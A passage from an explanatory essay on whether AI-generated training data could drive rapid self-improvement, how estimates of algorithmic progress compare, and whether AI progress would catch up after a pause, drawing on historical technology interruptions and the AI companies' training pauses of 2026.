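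Two of the paper's authors reach a similarly open conclusion in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They list a shortage of data among several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none of these reasons overwhelming and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Davidson, Reed and the data that nobody has recorded

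A July 2026 article in Transformer reports a disagreement about whether automated researchers could make the data they need. Davidson expects them to find learning algorithms that need far less data. Such learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's driverless cars needed. Davidson thinks AI could develop an efficient algorithm mostly in digital environments and then use it in other fields, with a small sample of human-made tasks to check that it works there. If some of the remaining data is expensive, he expects companies to pay for it.

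Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, replies that AI research itself depends on experience nobody has recorded, including much of what researchers know about choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Reed imagines every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that developers would first need months of such recordings, that their first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays could extend the takeoff by several years. He argues that more efficient learning wouldn't remove the problem, because the data doesn't exist yet.

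The comparison with human learning only partly supports Davidson. The teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave, so the 20 hours are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. But even someone who heard 150 words a minute through every waking hour of those years would hear only about 840 million words, or roughly 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek's recent pretraining corpus is about 40,000 times larger. People also learn from sight and touch, but the gap in language data is large enough to show that better algorithms are possible. It does not show that automated researchers would find them within months.

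Some evidence counts against the strongest version of Reed's argument. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Anthropic's models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The company ran this test itself, but the result suggests models can acquire at least some research judgment from the data already available. AI developers can also record more of their work than most employers, because their researchers increasingly work through coding agents that keep logs.

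Reed's argument is stronger for rare and expensive decisions. A developer might run thousands of small experiments in a month but only a few full-scale training runs in a year, and it may take several of those runs to learn whether a research programme was worth pursuing. Automated researchers can practise on small experiments, but methods that work at small scale don't always work at large scale, and more logging doesn't increase the number of large runs to learn from.

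Self-driving cars illustrate how slow learning from the real world can be. Transformer cites a case study of them by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of self-play, whereas developers of driverless cars have spent decades on a similar process of repeated improvement because safety and practical limits slow each round.

One round of testing can take years. Suppose human drivers have one fatal accident per 100 million miles, which is near the American rate. To be 95% confident that a new self-driving system is at least as safe, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A thousand cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take three years to cover that distance. Developers can learn sooner from near misses and minor crashes, but only to the extent that these predict fatal ones.

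The comparison is weaker for AI research, where a failed experiment usually hurts nobody and a small one can finish within hours. It is also based on learning algorithms that need a great deal of data, so it doesn't test Davidson's prediction that better algorithms will arrive. It applies best to work where mistakes are dangerous or results are slow, including medicine and much of engineering. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, expects models to need huge numbers of recorded examples from human experts in every such field.

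Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for research that a computer can score quickly, and Reed's is stronger for skills that people learn from a few costly projects. One growth model from Cunningham and colleagues has a similar split, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms while a lack of data slows its progress at other work. AI research also needs some of that other work, and by the bottleneck arithmetic even a modest share of it could reduce an explosion to a moderate speed-up.

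### How much past progress came from better data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The second part includes everything that compute doesn't explain, and Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Beren attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes far more material aimed at the skills that people test, much of it synthetic.

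Beren admits to having no detailed evidence and proposes an experiment to get some. A developer would train four models with equal compute, one for each combination of 2022 or 2025 training methods with 2022 or 2025 datasets. The results would show how much of the gain comes from data, how much from methods, and how much requires both. The experiment would be fairly cheap at small scale.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more specific about one case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay suggests how the 600-fold fall in cost might break down:

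6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (code optimisation) × 8 (better data) = 600.

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 45% of the part that isn't hardware. The essay says that its factors are guesses by someone who has never trained a language model. The better data here is a careful selection of educational web pages, not text that a model wrote, so even a reliable figure for its contribution wouldn't give the strength of the data loop.

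Estimates of overall algorithmic progress vary so much that attributing a share of it to AI-generated data would mean little anyway. The table lists some of the main estimates, each given as the factor by which the necessary compute falls per year. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range |
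|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Epoch AI, 2025, main method | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, 2025, direct comparison | Models of similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, 2025, median | Models from 2023–2025 of similar capability | 16× | – |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | The same models | 57× | – |
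| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), the source of the MIRI figures, measured how quickly later models reached a capability that an earlier model had already achieved. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better algorithms and data, in the highest capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Catching up may be much faster than advancing the frontier because followers can train on a leader's outputs and know that the goal is possible.

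Distillation makes this difference larger. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute makes this a gain of more than thirtyfold, although the student couldn't have existed without the teacher. Epoch AI left distilled models out of its main 2025 analysis for that reason. Scher included them, arguing that existing models will normally help to train later ones. But Epoch AI got similar results when it included them, so distillation can't explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

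The methods are also fragile. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The yearly rates for different levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, and some lines were fitted to only two or three models. Small samples like these can produce implausible rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold fall becomes a 244-million-fold fall. Epoch AI's main method avoids such lines but has to assume how capability rises with compute, and it based that assumption on only 12 of Meta's Llama models.

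Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that MIRI's result depended on a few inefficient models, especially Grok 3. Scher ran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thinks the estimate is too high, partly because newer models train more heavily for the tests and use more compute when they answer. Their forecasts were closer than the argument suggests. For one level of capability, Scher predicted a twentyfold fall over the next year and Shah about a thirteenfold one. MIRI also expects a twentyfold fall overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

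Some apparent progress may also come from using old ideas at larger scale. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Ho cites experiments in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who adopted the transformer once and kept scaling up would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything.

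Ho thinks that better data and this effect of scale both matter, but that data explains better why models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This matters for the data loop because a shortage of compute will slow automated researchers down if progress depends on scaling up. If progress comes mostly from better tasks and environments, they might keep making these with the compute they have. Ho considers an explosion driven only by better environments possible but doesn't know how likely it is.

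The loop contributes less to progress than better data does as a whole, because people write or select much of that data. If better data accounts for half of a tenfold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, and models make half of that contribution, then the yearly gain without the models' part would be 10^0.75, or about 5.6-fold. Progress would be a quarter slower on that scale, which is substantial but far smaller than the difference between takeoff and stagnation. No published measurement establishes either of the assumed halves.

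### What the observed trends can show

If the data loop were already speeding up progress strongly, measured capability should be rising faster and faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, but that rate has stayed roughly steady. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166 points.

The change in 2024 came around the time developers began training reasoning models on large numbers of tasks that a machine could check. This new source of data may have caused a one-time increase in the speed of progress, but better reinforcement learning, more spending or a shift in which skills the tests measured would explain the 2024 change equally well.

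Anthropic's system card of September 2026, a report on a model's abilities and risks, likewise finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. But even a 50% speedup, which would fit three years of work into two, would fall short of a doubling.

Reports from inside the companies suggest larger changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more research, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The steady index is also compatible with real productivity gains if improvements are getting harder to find at about the same rate.

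The trend can't show how much of the progress comes from software, let alone from data. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 6.5 points for each factor of e, a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency would by itself raise the index by

6.5 × ln(10) ≈ 15 points,

which leaves no room for growth in compute. A threefold gain in software would add about 7 points, and training compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to supply the other 8. Both combinations produce the same line, although software does all the work in one of them and less than half in the other.

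Separating the effect of data from that of other software is even harder, because developers have increased their compute, staff and data spending together, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what the companies spend on data. Developers also choose much of their data to improve the skills that benchmarks measure, so a rise in the index may overstate progress on other work. Beren compares this to coaching a child for an exam. The child does far better on the questions, but the marks don't measure how quickly the child would learn an unfamiliar subject.

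A more direct test would compare data from two generations of models. A developer could have its current model and the previous one each build a set of tasks with the same compute and human help, then train two identical new models, one on each set. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the advantage of the newer model's data was growing or shrinking. Developers have the models and pipelines to run this test, while outsiders mostly have only the finished models' scores.

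## The argument about catching up after a pause

A common objection to pausing AI development is that progress would be sudden once the pause ended. While developers held back from training more capable models, chips would get better, companies would save money for larger projects, and researchers would find better methods. Developers could then use several years of improvements at once. Writers call this unused potential an overhang. The word originally had a narrower meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software.

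Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the concern with an imaginary five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Safety researchers would then have less time to work with each new level of capability, and society less time to get used to it. Heninger writes that it might be better not to pause if rapid catch-up were certain, but nobody knows whether it would happen.

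### What would build up during a pause

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), describes AI as the top layer of a stack of technologies. If a policy holds back the top layer, the layers below keep improving. The same budget then buys a larger training run, better algorithms get more out of that run, and the prospect of a more capable model attracts a bigger budget. felipecalerof expects capability to snap back towards its old path, though not all the way.

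A reader who commented on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay that criticises this reasoning, put numbers on it. Over a three-year pause, three generations of chips, each four times as good for the money, would give 64 times as much computation per dollar. Algorithms would improve at least as much, and if spending on the largest run doubled every year, it would grow eightfold. The first run after the pause would then be effectively

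64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

times larger than the last one before it.

The hardware figure is too high, because NVIDIA's graphics cards, the commenter's example, have recently come out about two years apart. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes full catch-up without giving a reason to expect it. The figure of 32,768 is three years of 32-fold annual growth. It assumes that every input grows as if there had been no pause, and that developers can use all of that growth at once without having built any of the models in between.

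The essay argues that the inputs would grow more slowly during a pause. If developers stopped large training runs, they would want fewer chips, so chip-makers would invest less in research and production. Fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps also depend on earlier ones, so working through the overhang could take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have. Critics replied in the comments that people would keep buying chips to run existing models, and that new researchers would stay away only if they expected a very long pause. One critic guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if the policy only capped the largest runs.

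The point about existing models looks stronger now than it did when the essay was written in 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and the companies that made the bet would want to keep earning money from their data centres.

How quickly developers caught up would depend on whether construction had continued during the pause. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimate that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory four to five. If construction stopped along with training, developers would face these delays after the pause. If it continued, they could switch chips from serving customers to training almost at once. Epoch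 AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2025. After two years at that rate, the company would have nearly five times as much.

Compute also affects how fast methods improve, because researchers need it for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how long a task AI agents can complete and find that slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This result depends on the assumption that software alone cannot produce runaway progress, which is disputed. If the assumption holds, a pause that stopped companies from adding compute would leave a smaller overhang of ideas as well.

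### Returning to the old path or resuming at the old rate

The data argument appears in *Cruxes for overhang*, a post Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Impacts in 2023 (listed in the group's July to October newsletter, AI Impacts, 2023). The post starts from two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In the first, developers return to an underlying path of progress once they are free to, so the lasting delay, d, is 0. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length t sets capabilities back for good by d = t. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies in between but doesn't know where.

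He suggests imagining that somebody had trained a model in 2018 with as much computation as GPT-4 used several years later. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computation matters most, and developers who had more of it after a pause could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, they would also need whatever the field learned in the meantime.

Some of that learning comes from building models. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ the year before. AI progress also leads to more progress, because better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investment, help a company recruit and may supply data. Frightening capabilities could instead lead people to restrict AI, he notes. On balance, he expects the feedback to help progress, so a developer that pauses loses some of this help and is less likely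 to catch up fully.

The post also points out that an overhang leads to a burst of progress only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A ceiling on training compute that rose a little every year would let developers use the overhang gradually.

### The data argument, premise by premise

AI Impacts deals with data in only two sentences, and its one example is a chatbot that gathers ordinary language and records of how users interact with it. To reach the conclusion that full catch-up is less likely, the argument needs five premises:

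1. Capable models generate useful training data or lead people to generate it.
2. More capable models would supply useful data that existing models can't.
3. A pause prevents developers from building those models, so their data doesn't exist when the pause ends.
4. Later models would have been better with that data.
5. Developers can't make up for its absence immediately.

The developers' reports and the experiments with rewrites and self-play leave little doubt that models can generate useful data. Whether better models are necessary depends on the kind of data. Models larger than about 3 billion parameters seem to be little better at rewriting, so a pause would barely set developers back there. Better models probably matter more for creating tasks, since a model has trouble writing and checking exercises far beyond its ability.

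Usage logs can't be collected until the new model exists, because they record how people use it and where it fails. But logs go out of date, so those from the first of three skipped models would be of little use for training the fourth. The greater loss would be the improvement those logs would have brought to the second model, and through it to the third.

No public measurement shows how much such data improves frontier models. The conclusion that missing this data makes full catch-up less likely is still easy to accept, because even a one-week delay would be enough to support it. The length of the delay matters much more to anyone deciding whether to support a pause, and it depends mainly on how quickly developers could make the missing data.

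### How quickly developers could make the missing data

Suppose developers normally produce a new generation of models every 8 months, and each generation depends on data from the one before. They would then miss three generations during a 24-month pause. If each generation still takes 8 months afterwards, developers will stay 24 months behind where they would have been without the pause, but if they can make all the missing data at once, they will jump forward three generations.

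If a generation takes 4 months after the pause, progress runs at double speed. Developers then complete two generations in the time that the world without a pause would have completed one, so they gain one generation every 8 months and catch up after 24. In general, with a pause of P months, a normal generation time of g and a shorter one of h afterwards, catching up takes

T = P × h / (g − h).

| Months per generation after the pause | Time to catch up | Generations built by then |
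|---|---|---|
| 8 | never | – |
| 7 | 14 years | 24 |
| 6 | 6 years | 12 |
| 4 | 2 years | 6 |
| 2 | 8 months | 4 |
| 0 | at once | 3 |

A modest speed-up therefore leaves developers behind for a very long time. The formula also holds only if the faster pace lasts until they have caught up. If their preparation during the 24-month pause covered only the next three generations, those generations would take 12 months instead of 24, and the pace would then return to normal. Developers would remain 12 months behind.

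The same example shows why people who care about safety disagree about overhang. Suppose the third new generation is the first dangerous one. Without a pause, it arrives after 24 months. With the pause and 4-month generations, it arrives after 36, so everybody has another year to prepare. But the three generations now take 12 months to develop instead of 24, which leaves less time to study each model before the next. felipecalerof gives most weight to this loss of study time, arguing that preparation does the most good in a "critical window" just before capabilities become dangerous. On that view, a short pause well before the window gains nothing, and may do some harm if the faster progress that follows the pause happens during the window.

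*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that the time lost can't be very large. Many people who worry about overhang already expect the final approach to very powerful AI to last only a couple of years. For much of that time to be lost, developers would have to use up the overhang within months.

The speed of catch-up will also differ between kinds of data. Rewriting a collection of text is limited by computation, so a developer with five times as many chips could do it about five times as fast. Setting and solving tasks is harder to speed up. In the long self-play experiment with mathematical proofs, the proposer soon ran short of new kinds of problem when it didn't learn, so developers would have to alternate between training a model and building harder tasks for it. The speed of collecting usage logs depends on how long people take to react. Programmers respond to Cursor's suggestions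 within seconds, but if a model's main use is research projects that last two months, its developer must wait at least two months to learn how they turned out, however many chips it has. If each generation depended on such results from the one before, making up three missed generations would take at least six months.

### Data that accumulates during a pause

A pause can also leave developers with more training data. Existing models can keep writing text and building tasks, customers keep using them, and researchers may find better ways to filter and combine the results. All of this adds to the overhang. ChatGPT might yield something like six billion distinct, generally useful corrections a year, based on the earlier estimate, so a two-year pause might add twelve billion that OpenAI could use as soon as training resumed.

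A stockpile from old models can help only to a limited extent. In the experiment with a small model, the gains from plain rewriting levelled off at around 32 versions of each page. Tasks of the right difficulty for today's model may be too easy to teach anything to a model two generations later. Logs from an unchanged model also become repetitive. After two years, its developer would know its common faults very precisely but still nothing about its successor's.

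A pause can therefore be followed by both a sudden jump and a lasting delay, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. As a rough illustration, suppose a two-year pause prevents 30 points of progress on a capability scale. Chips, methods and stockpiled data could supply 20 of those points as soon as the pause ended, but the other 10 would depend on data from models that nobody built. Capability would jump by 20 points and then grow at its usual 15 points a year. If developers never made up the last 10 points, they would stay about eight months behind where they would have been without the pause.

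### Four kinds of pause

Whether a pause mainly prevents new data or mainly builds up a stockpile depends on what it forbids.

| Restriction | Text written by models | Tasks and environments | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Continues, and developers can test it by training models under the cap | Continue, built by gradually better models | Continue, including for new models under the cap |
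| Halt to all training | Existing models can write more, but nobody can test it by training | Existing models can build more, suited to their own level | Grow for existing models only |
| Halt to new releases | Continues, with the help of unreleased models | Continue, with the help of unreleased models | Grow for released models only |
| Halt to research | Stops, apart from what models write for customers | Stop | Grow as long as products stay available |

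A cap on training compute would do little to stop developers from using models to generate training data, and might even encourage it, because generating data doesn't count as training. A developer that has reached the cap could use its spare chips to have models write, test and select data, and get a better model out of the same training run. A commenter on the AI Impacts post made a similar argument about algorithms, suggesting that a cap would push researchers towards much more efficient methods, some of which would also work at larger scale. Stein-Perlman doubted this because he saw no reason why developers wouldn't already be looking for such methods. His objection is weaker for data, because a developer with a fixed supply of chips has to choose between training and generating data, and a cap changes which is the better use of them.

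If all training halts, no new model learns from the generated data, but developers can still stockpile it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes such a halt as a stopgap, during which companies would have to spend all their compute running existing models for outside customers. It lists as one of the proposal's biggest weaknesses that companies might generate data in advance for later use. It describes two further loopholes in a less strict version, in which 70% of compute must go to customers. An outside company could pay to run the model, generate synthetic data or graded attempts at tasks, and send the results back. The developer could also train on its logs.

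AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they save while serving customers. Compliance would be hard to check because suppliers of human-made data may use models without saying so, and auditors would have to trace where millions of examples came from. To prevent a jump in progress, the agreement would also have to stop companies from using data from the pause once training resumed, when they would have the strongest reasons to use it.

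If a policy forbids only new releases, developers can keep training and use each unreleased model to generate data for the next. AI Impacts notes that they can still learn how to build more powerful models to the extent that they learn from training rather than deployment. They would lose customer feedback on new models, which matters most for work that a machine can't check. Progress inside the companies might hardly slow down, and the public could get several generations of improvement at once when the pause ends.

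Progress would come closer to resuming at its old rate after a halt to research than after other kinds of pause, at least for data. Nobody would improve the pipelines or build new tasks during the halt, and only logs would accumulate. A research halt is also the hardest kind to enforce. felipecalerof expects that restricting the research companies, start-ups and academics can do would have very large downsides, both politically and in lost opportunities.

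AI Futures Project also has a proposal between these kinds, under which companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If writing training data counted as research, the newest model couldn't help train its immediate successor until those nine months had passed. With a new generation every eight months, each would have to be trained on data from a model two generations back, so the loop would continue with a longer delay in every cycle.

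### A pause by one developer or by all

A single developer's loss from pausing also depends on whether it can catch up afterwards. If a leading company could return to its old path, a pause would not permanently reduce its lead. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean using an advantage over rivals to slow down without falling behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this may not give a developer much time if everyone else is racing.

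The data argument is weaker when one developer pauses than when the whole industry does. While one company pauses, its rivals keep building models and generating data. The company can later read their papers, use their open models and train on their systems' outputs, so much of the synthetic data it missed will be available in some form. Its own usage logs are harder to replace, because customers may have moved to a better product. If every developer pauses, nobody builds the models that would have produced the missing data, so no developer can catch up by learning from rivals.

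A pause by the leader can also slow its followers. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. That implies Chinese companies would progress at a third to two-thirds of their usual pace, because they would have no newer American models to learn from or algorithms to adopt. These figures are a think tank's rough guesses, but followers who rely on a leader's models would clearly lose something if the leader stopped.

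Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic's report concludes that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verifiable pause by leading laboratories in several countries. But Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the danger is already great enough for a company to stop alone before others agree to, and that this would make it easier for them to follow.

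### The 2026 debate about pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter doesn't call for an immediate pause. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, said that he and most of the other signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Such a slowdown would keep the data loop running, so it would leave less data missing and less potential unused than a full stop would.

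Zvi lists three basic objections to a pause: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to delay, and AI won't become powerful enough to need a pause. The overhang argument is not one of them. Its proponents mostly accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, but dispute whether stopping would make it safer.

The sharpest recent version concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Its first step, in the summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, is a worldwide pause on new training runs, probably checked by verifying that data centres only run existing models. Software progress stays restricted from about 2030, but the supply of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a collapse of the agreement extremely dangerous. It expects about 100 times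 as much compute by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The speed-up would then be

5² = 25 times by 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times by 2040.

A process that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second. Forethought adds that software potential would also accumulate.

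This calculation extends one rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and missing data is one reason it might fail. Suppose a tenth of the original year was spent waiting for experiments, users or other things that more chips can't speed up. The process would then take at least five weeks, however much compute was available. That is still alarmingly short, so supporters of a pause can't dismiss the danger with the data argument alone.

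Plan A's answer is to make progress reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the compute the other had added since the agreement began, for example with kill switches. Data is much harder to destroy. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's corpus of 45 trillion tokens would be 180 terabytes and fit on ten large hard drives. A country could lose most of its new chips and still keep everything its models had written during the agreement, along with the methods for using it.

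A growing overhang also makes a restriction harder to maintain. felipecalerof points out that as chips and algorithms improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rules. Stockpiled data would add to the temptation. As a remedy, felipecalerof proposes a limit on research compute that authorities can tighten or relax, and a tax on compute below that limit, so that capabilities keep rising slowly.

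The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. Samuel Hammond, another writer whom Zvi quotes, thinks that several companies are close to automating all of AI research, including the creation of environments and data. He expects that improvements that now take three to six months would then arrive at least every 24 hours. The steady trend in measured capability gives little support for such an extreme forecast. But if it were right, the choice between the two models in the AI Impacts post would hardly matter for a pause that began after automation, because developers who resumed at the pre-pause rate would still produce a new generation every day. If the pause began earlier, developers would restart with models that still needed people for part of the data work, and they would have to build the automated systems before they could go any faster.

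The best case for restraint relies on rules that let developers advance in stages, rather than on a pause that ends all at once. Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire, but he thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause followed by an unchanged race. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability and let developers earn permission for the next step. Under these rules, they would use up stored chips, methods and data gradually, and collect new data from each model before building another. Critics can fairly answer that a government may not manage to lift the rules in an orderly way. A court could strike them down, or a rival's breakthrough could frighten a country into dropping them suddenly, and developers would then be free to use everything they had stored.

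## Evidence from past interruptions, recent pauses and followers

Nobody has halted all AI development and restarted it, so the evidence about catching up is indirect. It comes partly from other technologies whose development stalled for a while, and partly from AI companies that stopped some of their work for a few weeks in 2026. Developers behind the leaders also show how quickly a company can reach a level that others have already reached.

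### Interruptions in other technologies

Heninger searched for past examples of overhang. He used 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for average cost and output over time. He looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

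Only the land speed record came close. It stood at about 370 miles per hour in 1939, when the Second World War stopped further attempts. It rose to 394 in 1947 and then hardly moved until a jet-powered car reached 407 in 1963. By the end of 1965 it was 601. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, so the key input had improved while the record was not being broken, which fits the overhang argument.

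The timing fits less well. The surge came 18 years after the war ended, because private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. The surge also stopped slightly short of the old trend, and another standstill followed. After an earlier interruption in the same record, progress resumed at about its previous rate. So this technology behaved like each of Stein-Perlman's two models at different times.

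The other candidates were weaker. Fibre-optic cable capacity returned fully to its trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three changes at once instead of the usual one. American Prohibition was a real ban with a clear end, but Heninger found no data on the cost of making alcohol before and after it, though he did find that people drank less afterwards.

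Heninger concludes that catch-up is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He searched several hundred graphs, but this is weaker evidence than the number implies, because many of them had no clear trend. Many others showed a pause followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't count how many of those pauses had an outside cause, and only those resemble a pause imposed by policy. He also points out that bans rarely end without some restrictions remaining. When scientists ended a 1974 ban on recombinant DNA experiments, they replaced it with strict guidelines. That would explain why examples are scarce, and it is also a reason to expect AI progress to restart more slowly.

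A reader then suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty had limited battleship building, and after it lapsed in 1936 the United States built warships very quickly. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies. The American figures seemed to show catch-up and the Italian figures perhaps did, but those of the other great powers did not.

He soon stopped trusting the data, after a naval historian pointed out that they mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and that some figures seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. The reader replied that aircraft carriers mattered more than total tonnage, and calculated that the American carrier fleet had grown more than eightfold during the war. The disputed tonnage figures show a rise from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11 million in 1945, or 5.75-fold. But the country was at war by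 then, and would have built many ships even if no treaty had restricted it before. Tonnage also measures how much a country builds rather than how good its best ship is, so it is closer to a count of AI chips than to a measure of AI capability. The case does suggest that the crisis that ends an AI agreement may also make governments spend far more than they would have otherwise.

None of these technologies has a data loop like the one in AI. A racing car doesn't produce the material for building a faster one, although each attempt teaches its engineers something. The land speed record is therefore evidence that better hardware can accumulate during a pause, but it is little help in judging the effect of missing data. The cars' designers also borrowed from aircraft makers, who had kept building and flying jets throughout the pause. AI developers would have a similar advantage after a pause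 if their existing models had stayed in use and they could learn from the logs.

Nuclear power is the closest of Heninger's comparisons, because its builders learned by building. Costs fell steadily in the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Supporters hope that looser rules would cut costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If costs caught up with the old trend, they would fall a millionfold, which nobody expects. The rules are still in place, so this is evidence only of what people expect, but it shows how odd full catch-up would seem in an industry that depends on accumulated experience.

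### The pauses of 2026

The AI pauses of 2026 bear more directly on the question but were much shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after security incidents involving their models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

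The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's decision to stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the incident that prompted it. OpenAI stopped one training run first and the rest later, so the full halt probably lasted less than 11 days.

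Anthropic describes its own interruptions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks over the summer. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April, well before the incidents.

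| Interruption | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, about a month | Changes to the environments that train its main models | Testing and repair of existing environments |
| OpenAI, summer, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Customer products and other research |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
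| Anthropic, summer, several weeks | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT, access for outside developers and releases of cheaper models |

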